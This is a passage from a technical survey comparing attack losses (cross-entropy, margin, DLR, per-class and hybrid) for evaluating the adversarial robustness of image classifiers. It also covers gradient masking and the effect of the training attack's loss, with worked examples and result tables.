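The guarantee does not hold for networks that are nonlinear within the budget. The last layer of a network is usually linear, so Gowal and colleagues treat the network as a linear classifier whose inputs are the outputs of the earlier layers. The budget is a box in pixel space, but the earlier layers can distort it into a nonconvex set. Their counterexamples have two input dimensions, three classes and a nonconvex allowed set. In one of them, the ordinary margin loss leads to the worst input from more starting points than the per-class attack does, but shifting the input slightly reverses the result.

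They also measured how close real networks are to linear. They computed the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points within the budget around each of ten test images. If these gradients nearly all lie along a few directions, the network is close to linear there. Three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than three networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack results fit this pattern. For equal computation, the per-class attack was stronger on the CIFAR-10 networks and on the smallest and most linear MNIST network, while ordinary PGD was stronger on the two larger MNIST networks.

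### When averaging cancels the sideways movement

In the one-dimensional example, a lucky start is enough to save the ordinary attack. In the three-class linear model by Robey and colleagues, cross-entropy misses the error even with a perfect search. The model has two inputs and the logits

$$z_1 = -x_2 \qquad z_2 = -x_1 \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The image is the point (0, −1). Its correct class is 1, and its logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Moving it up lowers the logit of the correct class. Moving it right raises the logit of class 3 and lowers that of class 2 by the same amount, and moving it left does the opposite.

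By the formula above, the gradient of cross-entropy points in the direction $(p_3 - p_2,\; p_2 + p_3)$. On the central axis, classes 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the sideways terms cancel and the attacker moves straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0. The logits of both wrong classes are now closer to that of class 1, but the model still predicts class 1. This point maximizes cross-entropy within the budget.

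The per-class attack on class 3 instead moves diagonally, in the direction (1, 1), and stops at about (0.57, −0.43). The logits there are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts class 3. The attack on class 2 ends at the mirror image of this point and also succeeds.

| | Straight up | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | (0, 0.80) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
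| Margin | −0.20 | +0.13 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

The result depends on the round budget, which forces the attacker to give up some upward movement to move sideways. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.8 would let the attacker move the full 0.8 in both directions at once. Cross-entropy would then reach its maximum of 1.16 at the corners, and the classifier is wrong at both upper corners. The example is therefore good evidence that averaging over classes can misdirect an attack, but it does not show that this happens under the $\ell_\infty$ budget that most image benchmarks use.

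The margin loss can also fail where cross-entropy succeeds. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which PGD on the margin loss stays stuck at one point while PGD on cross-entropy finds an error. The weights printed in the paper do not reproduce this, because they put the nearest border 0.5 from the image, beyond the budget of 0.4. The one-dimensional example above makes the same point without that problem.

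### Which wrong classes attacks reach in trained networks

Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong classes, but attacks tend to end in only a few of them. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn and colleagues (2021) attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 models with the DLR loss and found that, averaged over the models, the wrong predictions were concentrated in a small number of classes.

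This may be because the other borders are out of reach, in which case the attack misses nothing, or because they are within reach but the attack never goes there. Counting the classes that one attack reaches cannot show which is true, since each altered image ends in only one class.

Schwinn and colleagues compared the classes reached by different losses on one model. Attacks using DLR never made that model predict "car" or "truck", possibly in part because the loss moves away from the class with the third-highest logit. One model is not enough to establish a general difference between the losses.

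Melamed and colleagues give more direct evidence that attacks miss reachable classes. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which leaves out more than 99% of the wrong classes on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with a thousand classes. Their alternative, MALT, takes the hundred classes with the highest logits, estimates the distance to each class's border with the formula above, and runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss against the nine that appear closest.

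On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. The margin loss does not depend on such a class unless it becomes the highest-scoring wrong class, and cross-entropy gives it almost no weight. In tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more, with about a fifth of the computation. MALT does not change the loss, so the additional errors come from a better choice of target class. The small number of additional errors also suggests that these overlooked classes account for few of a robust model's failures.

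A comparison by Gowal and colleagues suggests that the choice of class can affect which defence looks better. They tested two ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained against attacks with random target classes. One had extra denoising layers and looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under the per-class attack. Gowal and colleagues suspect that the network with the extra layers has fewer reachable wrong classes, which would make ordinary PGD less effective, but they did not count those classes.

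### Which directions the perturbations take

Two attacks that end in the same wrong class may still change the image in different ways. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images on an undefended ImageNet network. Every attack had a fixed target class, so the attacks could differ only in how they reached it. They followed the gradient of cross-entropy, the signs of that gradient, or the gradient of the target's logit alone, or they used a margin-type loss.

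When every step added the same total amount of change, attacks using cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to reach the target, compared with 80 for the single logit, 95 for the margin-type loss and 116 for the signs of the cross-entropy gradient. Cross-entropy also reached the target with the smallest Euclidean change. The losses left different traces in the images. A network trained to tell altered images from clean ones was right 79% of the time when the attack used cross-entropy, 91% with the margin-type loss and 96% with the signs of the cross-entropy gradient.

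Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) call such traces signatures. In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, they trained a network to identify which attack, if any, had altered a CIFAR-10 image. The options were no attack, PGD on cross-entropy, two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, an attack that changes only a small patch, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest border. The network was right 57.5% of the time when given only the image, and 94.2% when also given the perturbation.

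Most of this difference may have little to do with the loss. The five attacks also differ in their norms, step sizes and budgets, and in how much of the image they change. The closest comparison is between PGD and the $\ell_\infty$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both used the same three budgets. The network recognised 99.9% of the PGD perturbations and 71.6% of the Carlini-Wagner ones, but the two attacks used different step sizes. The attacked models were also ordinary networks, whose decision boundaries are much closer to the images than those of robust networks.

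Antoniou and colleagues studied search directions on three robust CIFAR-10 models by changing the loss midway through a PGD attack. The attack maximized one loss for 50 steps, then continued from the point it had reached with another loss for 50 more. They measured the distance between successive points, averaged over 100 images. With a single loss, this distance shrank as the run went on. When the loss changed, the distance rose suddenly, which they take as a sign that the search becomes more diverse.

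Each step moves a pixel value by a fixed amount unless the value is already at its limit and the gradient pushes it further out. The distance between successive points therefore mainly reflects how many pixel values are still moving. The sudden rise in this distance means that the new loss has moved many values away from their limits, because its gradient has different signs there. It does not show that the search has moved to another wrong class.

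The attack results help show which losses give different directions. On all 25 robust models tested, an attack that switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss or DLR caused the model to misclassify more images than an equally long attack using either loss alone. Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed almost nothing. This agrees with the gradient formulas, which give these two losses nearly the same direction close to the decision border.

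### Why random restarts add little

In the one-dimensional example, extra random starts would soon find the error. Even in the harder variant, where 13% of starting points succeed, 20 starts would find it 94% of the time. Restarts help much less on real networks. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 models stopped improving as they added restarts, and that a per-class attack with one start per class was stronger than ordinary PGD with hundreds of starts.

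The number of pixels can explain much of this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a logit difference is linear and equally sensitive to all of them. The best attack moves every value by ε in the helpful direction, so the effects add up. A random start moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, so most of the effects cancel. The logit difference then typically changes by $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3072}$, or about 1%, of what the attack can achieve. Random starts that are far apart in pixel space therefore produce almost the same logit differences, and they usually have the same strongest rival.

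Antoniou and colleagues cite earlier work by Tashiro and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. The earlier work's remedy is to push the logits in a random direction for the first few steps, so that the main search starts from points where the network's outputs differ.

Switching between losses can be seen as another way to choose a starting point, since the second loss starts where the first stops. Antoniou and colleagues compared switching with two separate 50-step runs from the unchanged image, one on cross-entropy and one on the margin loss, counting an image as broken if either run succeeded. On all 15 CIFAR-10 models, the two short runs broke more images than 100 steps on either loss alone. The starting points weren't random, so the gain must come from images that only one of the two losses breaks.

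A single run that switched losses halfway did even better on all of these models, and it worked best with cross-entropy first. This may be because cross-entropy takes all the wrong classes into account before the margin loss narrows the attack to one, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

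## How far attack losses disagree on the same model

Attacks that follow different losses can end at different images, but the number of failures each one finds is what matters in a test. On most adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy is a few percentage points higher under the weakest common loss than under the strongest. On a few networks the difference is 20 points or more, often because one of the losses gives the attack a useless gradient.

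### Gradients that round to zero

The cross-entropy gradient is close to zero when the model is very confident. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so a tiny gradient does no harm as long as the computer stores it correctly. Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers below roughly $10^{-45}$.

The table shows what happens to the two-pixel cat image when its logits grow. The model's predictions are the same in every row.

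| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the wrong classes together | Gradient for the first pixel, exact | Gradient in single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 20 | $2.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 200 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-86}$ | 0 |

With a factor of 20, the probability of cat is 0.999999998, which single precision rounds to exactly 1. This makes $p_y - 1$ zero in the gradient, which removes the term that lowers the cat logit and leaves only the term that raises the dog logit. The gradient's sign is still right here, but it would be wrong for a pixel whose increase lowers the cat logit by 0.05 and the dog logit by 0.03. Raising that pixel helps the attack, but following the computed gradient would lower it. With a factor of 200,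 the probability of dog also becomes zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move.

Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies rounding and underflow errors as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness. Yu proposes a loss with a scaling factor chosen to keep these errors small. This loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

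Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero in a published CIFAR-10 network that classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. As a result, 100 steps of PGD achieved little, but dividing all the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. In their larger comparison, the network's robust accuracy was 78.94% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and about 40% under Auto-PGD on the margin loss.

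A simple way to detect such a failure is to give the attack a very large budget. If every pixel may take any value, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so a model that ever gives two different answers has a true robust accuracy of zero. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a model, CaiT-C, on which Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed this test even after extensive tuning. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with what they call a modified DLR loss. Their formula has no denominator, which makes it the ordinary margin loss. They do not say whether vanishing gradients caused the failure.

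### Logit scale and the choice of classes

Rescaling the logits also changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. In the cat example, dog has 79% of the total weight on the wrong classes. If all logits are ten times smaller, its share falls to 38%, with 33% for horse and 28% for truck. If they are ten times larger, dog has practically all the weight, and the cross-entropy gradient points the same way as the margin loss gradient. A cross-entropy attack can therefore move towards different borders on two networks that make identical predictions.

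Scaling up the logits doesn't change the direction of the margin loss's gradient, so PGD takes the same steps unless the values become too large or too small for floating-point arithmetic. DLR avoids this numerical problem too, but its gradient involves only three logits. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a probability margin loss, which subtracts the correct class's probability from that of the most probable other class. Every logit affects this loss through the softmax denominator, but its gradient still vanishes as the correct class's probability approaches 1.

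Cross-entropy has an advantage against defences that add randomness to the network. Because such a network can classify the same input differently on different runs, an attack has to make the correct class unlikely, and a narrow lead for another class is not enough. Maximising cross-entropy directly lowers the probability of the correct class. On nine such defences, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies 0.6 to 5.4 points lower with cross-entropy than with DLR.

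Changing the loss strengthens an attack much less if the network's output jumps as the input changes. One such network kept 39.99% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 32.34% under the per-class DLR attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 20.44%.

### Imbalanced gradients

Even an exactly computed gradient can mislead an attack. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which one part is so much larger than the other that the attack moves in the wrong direction.

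They illustrate this with a diagram of a two-class problem that has a single input $x$ and a budget of 2. These curves behave in the same way:

$$z_1 = 2 - 0.5x + 0.15x^3 \qquad\qquad z_2 = -0.1x + 0.5x^2$$

The original input is $x = 0$, and class 1 is correct. A step to the right lowers $z_1$ at a rate of 0.5, while a step to the left raises $z_2$ at a rate of only 0.1. PGD on the margin loss therefore moves right to $x = 2$, where $z_1 = 2.2$ and $z_2 = 1.8$, and the model still classifies the input correctly. An attack that maximises $z_2$ alone moves left to $x = -2$, where $z_1 = 1.8$ and $z_2 = 2.2$, and the model misclassifies the input. PGD on the margin loss would also succeed from any start to the left of about −0.35, so changing either the starting point or the loss can make the attack succeed.

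Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance in real networks at the pixels where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs. They add up the size of the margin gradient over the pixels where the first part is larger, do the same where the second part is larger, and divide the higher total by the lower. A ratio of 1 means the parts are balanced. Some adversarially trained networks had much higher average ratios over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary network or one trained with standard PGD.

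They then attacked five adversarially trained networks with 20 steps of PGD, using cross-entropy, the margin loss and each part of the margin loss alone. On the network trained with standard PGD, each part was weaker than the full margin loss, as expected from half the information. On the other four, raising only the highest wrong logit was a stronger attack than using the full margin loss. Lowering only the correct logit did about as well as cross-entropy on these networks, which suggests that this part also dominated cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to training, particularly to label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully certain.

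On one of the four networks, they found an image whose margin loss hardly changed when the image moved in the direction that lowers the correct logit, but rose sharply when it moved in the opposite direction. An attack could succeed on that image by first making the network more confident in the correct class. However, a high imbalance ratio alone does not predict how much an ordinary attack overestimates robustness.

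Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, has two stages. First, PGD maximises only one part of the margin loss, switching between the two parts from one restart to the next, to move the search away from the region where one part dominates. It then continues from that point with the full margin loss, which returns the search to the goal of misclassification. In an early version of the paper, the attack lowered the robust accuracy of six out of 17 defences by more than two points compared with the best single alternative attack.

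On more typical robust networks, the attack has no clear advantage over changing the loss during the run. Antoniou and colleagues compared it with a run that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss and then to DLR, using the same step-size schedule for both. Over 15 CIFAR-10 models, the results differed by less than half a point, and the three-loss run was stronger on 13 of them.

### How much the average gap depends on a few models

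Croce and Hein measured the effect of the loss on 43 models for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, using 100 steps and five restarts for each attack. With Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR. The corresponding figures for the best version of PGD with a fixed step size were 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47%. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered the average by about four to five points, and replacing the fixed step size with Auto-PGD lowered it by about one to two.

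These averages make the typical difference look larger than it was. Three networks account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss:

- a CIFAR-10 network with 85.58% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and less than 0.2% under the margin loss
- the CIFAR-10 network with vanishing gradients, with 78.94% and about 40%
- an MNIST network with 23.83% and 0%

On the other 40 models, the average gap was only about 1.2 points, and cross-entropy was the stronger attack on roughly a third of them.

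DLR also outperforms the margin loss mainly by avoiding bad failures. On one model, robust accuracy was 21 points higher under the margin loss than under DLR, while it was never more than five points higher under DLR. Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on models trained with the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the Euclidean length of the change.

Antoniou and colleagues later compared losses on 25 robust models from RobustBench, where such extreme failures are less common. Each attack started from the clean image and took 100 steps of fixed size without restarts. The margin loss was the best single loss on 22 models, cross-entropy was best on two, and the two tied on one. DLR was never the best, although it had the best average in 2020. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the models, and its last column shows the result of switching from cross-entropy to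 DLR.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 53.55 | 50.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.00 | 51.88 | 51.97 | 51.43 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 33.17 | 30.84 | 32.34 | 29.43 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 38.78 | 37.62 | 38.04 | 35.26 |

An attack that switches from cross-entropy to the margin loss was stronger than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. The first two rows show that the gain doesn't depend on a large gap between the single losses. Switching gains two points on the ResNet-50, where the two losses give almost equal accuracies, but less than half a point on the ResNet-18, where they differ by four points.

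### Current figures for single and per-class attacks

Al-Najjar and Jelasity report more recent measurements in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026. They ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps on 12 robust networks. The five in the table all use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The budget is 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$.

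| Data and norm | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Per-class DLR | Seconds: cross-entropy, hybrid, per-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.44 | 67.29 | 272, 275, 1,938 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.94 | 38.81 | 213, 215, 1,241 |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 68.27 | 66.21 | 64.72 | 64.02 | 732, 742, 4,965 |
| Tiny ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.40 | 31.28 | 648, 648, 3,294 |
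| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 84.45 | 83.86 | 83.65 | 83.63 | 283, 288, 2,339 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, robust accuracy is three to six points higher against cross-entropy than against the per-class attack. The gap is widest on Tiny ImageNet, at 6.15 points, though switching from cross-entropy to ordinary DLR accounts for most of it. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the gap is only 0.82 points. More classes may widen the gap, but it also exceeds four points on SVHN, which has only ten classes.

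The per-class attack takes five to eight times as long as a single run. The hybrid takes only as long as one run and comes within 0.7 points of the per-class attack on all five networks, and within 0.15 points on four. It builds on a simpler version that uses cross-entropy for the gradient Auto-PGD computes before its main loop and DLR for the rest. This change lowered robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 32.52% to 31.44%, closing most of the gap between DLR and the per-class attack. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy was much weaker, leaving robust accuracy at 36.45%.

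The full hybrid adds a few steps at the beginning of the main loop. In these steps, the attack maximises the negative of the per-class DLR loss for the class with the tenth-highest logit:

$$\frac{z_y - z_{\pi_{10}}}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe this as pushing the image away from the tenth class. The formula's denominator has another effect. While the answer is correct, $z_y$ and $z_{\pi_1}$ are the same logit, and the value rises when that logit falls or when the third and fourth logits rise. The first steps therefore bring more rival classes closer before DLR concentrates on the strongest one. This may explain part of the improvement, though the comparison does not isolate this effect.

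### Eight losses in one attack

Switching uses one loss at a time, whereas *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight together. Four are cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and a boosted cross-entropy, which adds a term for the probability of the strongest wrong class. The other four are formulas from earlier automated searches for new losses.

One altered image rarely maximises eight losses at once, so the attack maintains a set of $K$ altered versions of each photograph. In simplified form, it solves

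$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K} \; \min_{i} \; \max_{k} \; L_i(x + \delta_k)$$

For each loss $L_i$, the attack takes the highest value among the $K$ altered images, then tries to raise the lowest of these values. Smooth versions of the minimum and the inner maximum provide a gradient, and Auto-PGD updates all $K$ images together. With $K = 1$, the same image is used for all eight losses.

The published formula gives the losses equal weights without first putting them on a common scale, so they do not necessarily have equal influence. While the model's answer is correct, the margin loss and DLR are negative, so the minimum tends to be one of them.

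Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 17 RobustBench models with 50 steps. With five altered images per photograph, it produced an error rate on the test images 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. Its result was always within 0.2 points of that from eight separate attacks, one for each loss. On every model, the strongest of those eight used one of the searched formulas rather than one of the four more familiar losses.

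They also examined which losses were high on the same altered image. After rescaling each loss, they counted it as high on an image if it exceeded 75% of the highest value in the image's set. By this measure, all eight losses were high on 61.3% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet. On the remaining images, the two most common patterns were high values for the four familiar losses and two searched formulas, and high values for only the other two searched formulas.

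Unlike the rest, those two formulas don't refer to the correct class. One is highest when all classes have equal probabilities, and the other rises as the top probability falls. Both are higher when the output is uncertain, whether the answer is right or wrong, while maximizing cross-entropy or the margin loss keeps lowering the correct class's score even after the model has made an error. This may be why the two groups of losses peak on different images.

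Guo and colleagues used the patterns to choose a smaller combination of three formulas found by search, including one of the two that ignore the correct class. On a large CIFAR-10 network, this combination raised the error rate to 33.51% with one altered image per photograph, the same rate the eight-loss attack reached with five. Combining cross-entropy, margin and DLR in the same way reached only 31.19%, slightly less than the 31.43% for cross-entropy alone. That combination did worse than cross-entropy alone on all four networks they tested. The same three losses work well in sequence, so the result depends on how losses are combined as well as which ones are chosen.

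### Whether the failures are disjoint or nested

Suppose one attack makes a model misclassify 2,200 photographs and another makes it misclassify 2,500. If the two sets don't overlap, the attacks together succeed on 4,700 photographs, and a defence has to deal with both. If the first set lies inside the second, the weaker attack adds no new failures. We can distinguish these cases only by measuring robust accuracy against both attacks combined.

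The CIFAR-10 network in the table from Al-Najjar and Jelasity classifies 9,244 of 10,000 clean test images correctly. The cross-entropy attack breaks 2,216 of these, the per-class attack breaks 2,515, and the two together break 2,513. Combining attacks can't break fewer images than one of them does alone, so the shortfall of two images must come from running the per-class attack a second time. Within that variation between runs, adding cross-entropy to the per-class attack doesn't break any more images.

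The other combinations give almost the same result. Al-Najjar and Jelasity added cross-entropy, DLR and their hybrids, one at a time, to the per-class attack on the 12 networks. The largest further drop in robust accuracy was 0.20 points, on a CIFAR-100 network, and no addition lowered it by more than 0.08 points on the other 11. The per-class attack therefore already succeeds on almost every input that the single-loss attacks break.

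Guo and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network using Auto-PGD with each of their eight losses and five restarts per loss, and counted a photograph as broken if any of the 40 runs succeeded. Robust accuracy was 67.33%, compared with 67.29% for the per-class attack alone. The two studies used different numbers of steps, but the similar results suggest that both attacks are close to the limit of what gradient search can find on this network.

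Cross-entropy and ordinary DLR each seem to break some images that the other misses. Croce and Hein attacked a randomised defence on 1,000 images and measured a robust accuracy of 30.1% under cross-entropy, 31.9% under DLR and 26.3% under the two combined. Adding DLR to cross-entropy broke a further 3.8% of the 1,000 images, and adding cross-entropy to DLR broke a further 5.6%. The results were similar for a second randomised defence. Some of these extra failures may be due to chance, because a randomised defence's predictions change from run to run.

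On some older models, other attacks also break images that the per-class attack misses. On one well-behaved CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 59.54% under the per-class attack and 59.53% under all four AutoAttack components together, a difference of one image. On a network with masked gradients, accuracy was 33.61% under the per-class attack, 31.19% under FAB, and 29.35% under the full combination. FAB and Square Attack differ from the per-class attack in search method as well as objective, so changing the loss alone might not have found the extra failures.

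The per-class attack isn't always the strongest DLR attack. On six of nine MNIST models, ordinary DLR with five restarts found more errors than nine per-class runs. The evidence for nesting is therefore strongest for current adversarially trained networks on colour photographs. Even there, nesting depends on choosing the right target classes, as MALT's extra successes on ImageNet showed.

In mixture training, combining cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR will therefore seldom break a photograph that a thorough per-class attack would leave intact. The mixture can still improve on a single weak loss. Cross-entropy misses about 12% of the photographs that the per-class attack breaks on the CIFAR-10 network, and about 18% on Tiny ImageNet. A mixture could recover many of these with less compute than a separate run for every wrong class. A single hybrid attack could do the same, so it is the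 natural baseline for any claim that several losses are necessary.

Even when one loss breaks every photograph that another breaks, the two may change different pixels or lead to different wrong classes. Robust accuracy counts each shared photograph as one failure, but a network trains on particular altered versions, and learning to resist one may still leave it wrong on the other. Training attacks also usually take about ten steps, compared with 50 or 100 in these tests, so each loss may miss failures that a longer search would find.

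## What training against one attack loss leaves open

A network that resists the attack it was trained on can still fail under another loss, for two reasons. The training attack may never have produced the failures that the other loss finds, so the network could not learn from them. Or training may have caused gradient masking, distorting the network's gradients until the training attack stopped working.

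Whether adding a second loss to training helps depends on why the failures remain. If they were just missing from the training examples, an attack on the second loss will add them. If the gradients are misleading, they may misdirect the second attack too, because every loss gets its gradient through the same network. A more thorough search may then help more than another loss.

A network that trained only against the horse margin in the two-pixel example would have unseen failures. Its gradients are accurate, and a few steps on the dog margin find the error. For an example of masking, take a classifier with a single input, a budget of 8 and the margin loss

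$$m(\delta) = -1 + 0.65\,\delta - 0.0875\,\delta^2$$

The classifier is correct at δ = 0 and wrong for δ between about 2.2 and 5.3. An attack that takes one step of size 8 in the direction of increasing loss at δ = 0 skips the errors. It ends at δ = 8, where the margin loss is −1.4 and the classifier is correct by a larger margin than on the unchanged input. PGD with steps of size 2, using the same loss, finds an error at δ = 4 on its second step.

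### Tests for gradient masking

Researchers look for masking by giving the attack an advantage that should make little difference if the gradients are sound:

- **More steps.** Accuracy normally levels off as PGD takes more steps. A large late drop suggests that the shorter attack had stalled.
- **No gradients.** Square Attack should find fewer failures than an attack that can use the gradients.
- **Transferred examples.** An attacker can make adversarial examples on another network and try them on this one. They should succeed less often than examples made for this network.

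Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, studied several defences that they suspected of masking. One was feature scattering, which finds its training examples by maximising an optimal transport distance. They also built an attack in which a second, unmasked network guides the search. The first four rows of the table are from their study. The last row is from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, for an ImageNet network trained against a single-step attack. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy the same study reports for that network.

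| Test | Network | Ordinary attack | Test attack | Lowest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 PGD steps instead of 10 | Feature scattering, SVHN | 60.6 | 25.7 | 7.9 |
| 100 PGD steps instead of 10 | Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 68.6 | 38.9 |
| Square Attack instead of cross-entropy | Feature scattering, CIFAR-100 | 44.8 | 24.7 | 0.7 |
| Square Attack instead of cross-entropy | Feature scattering, SVHN | 24.5 | 65.7 | 7.9 |
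| Examples from another network | Single-step Inception v3, ImageNet | 73.4 | 63.7 | 35.2 |

Running the attack for more steps revealed feature scattering's false robustness on SVHN but hardly changed its measured robustness on CIFAR-10, where the steered attack later showed that much of it was false. Square Attack revealed the problem on CIFAR-100 but missed most of the failures on SVHN. A positive result on any of these tests is therefore strong evidence of masking, but a negative result does little to rule it out.

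Another symptom of masking is robust accuracy that stays above zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers for paper ballots, no iterative attack on cross-entropy reduced any ResNet-20 network's accuracy to zero, and one of these attacks left 16% of the images correctly classified. Only a single-step attack, which should have been the weakest, reached zero, and it did so on just one of the networks. Croce and Hein noticed that fixed-step PGD beat Auto-PGD mainly on models where the best step size was 2ε, which is large enough to cross the whole budget in one step. They attribute this to masking too.

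No test identifies unseen failures directly, but they are the more likely explanation when the masking tests find no masking and a short attack on a different loss still makes the model misclassify many images.

### Changing only the loss of the training attack

The clearest comparison is a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, which paired three attack losses with both the ordinary and the TRADES weight updates. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps per image, then repeated the training with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier.

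Each network was then tested in two ways. The weaker test ran 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The stronger test ran Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on DLR, each for 100 steps with five restarts, followed by the per-class MultiTargeted attack for 200 steps with ten restarts.

| Update | Training attack's loss | Margin PGD | Suite | Drop | Margin PGD, extra data | Suite, extra data | Drop, extra data |
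|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 | 61.46 | 58.41 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary | KL | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 | 59.49 | 56.89 | 2.60 |
| Ordinary | Margin | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 | 61.53 | 55.18 | 6.35 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 | 61.25 | 58.98 | 2.27 |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 | 61.11 | 59.45 | 1.66 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 | 61.37 | 57.82 | 3.55 |

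With extra data and the ordinary update, the margin-trained network has the highest accuracy of all six networks under margin PGD but the lowest under the suite, so anyone who tested only with margin PGD would have picked the wrong network.

The suite has more steps and restarts as well as more losses, so the margin-trained network's drop of 6.35 points is not due to the loss alone. The cross-entropy network lost 3.05 points under the same change of test. The remaining 3.3 points are a better estimate of the drop due to margin training, and the same subtraction gives 2.9 points without extra data. Even this estimate slightly favours cross-entropy, because margin PGD is the margin-trained network's own training attack with more steps, so it overstates that network's initial robustness and makes the later drop larger.

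Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as gradient masking. They may well be right, but the table does not show which attack in the suite broke the additional images, so it cannot rule out failures that margin training missed. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy could have exposed such failures. If the per-class margin attack broke the images instead, the 40-step search had stalled on the same loss the network trained on, which would point to masking.

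With the ordinary update, the network trained on KL does worse under both tests than the one trained on cross-entropy, but its accuracy drops less between them. Without extra data, its clean accuracy is higher, at 88.21% compared with 84.85%. The KL training attack seems to be weaker, and the weaker test is enough to show this.

The TRADES update roughly halves the drop in robust accuracy from margin training. Within TRADES, cross-entropy is the best attack loss without extra data and KL is the best with it, but the two differ by only 0.85 and 0.47 points. When Gowal and colleagues trained the cross-entropy baseline ten times, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point. The drop from margin training is much larger than that, but it is less certain whether cross-entropy or KL is better.

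### Training loss against test loss

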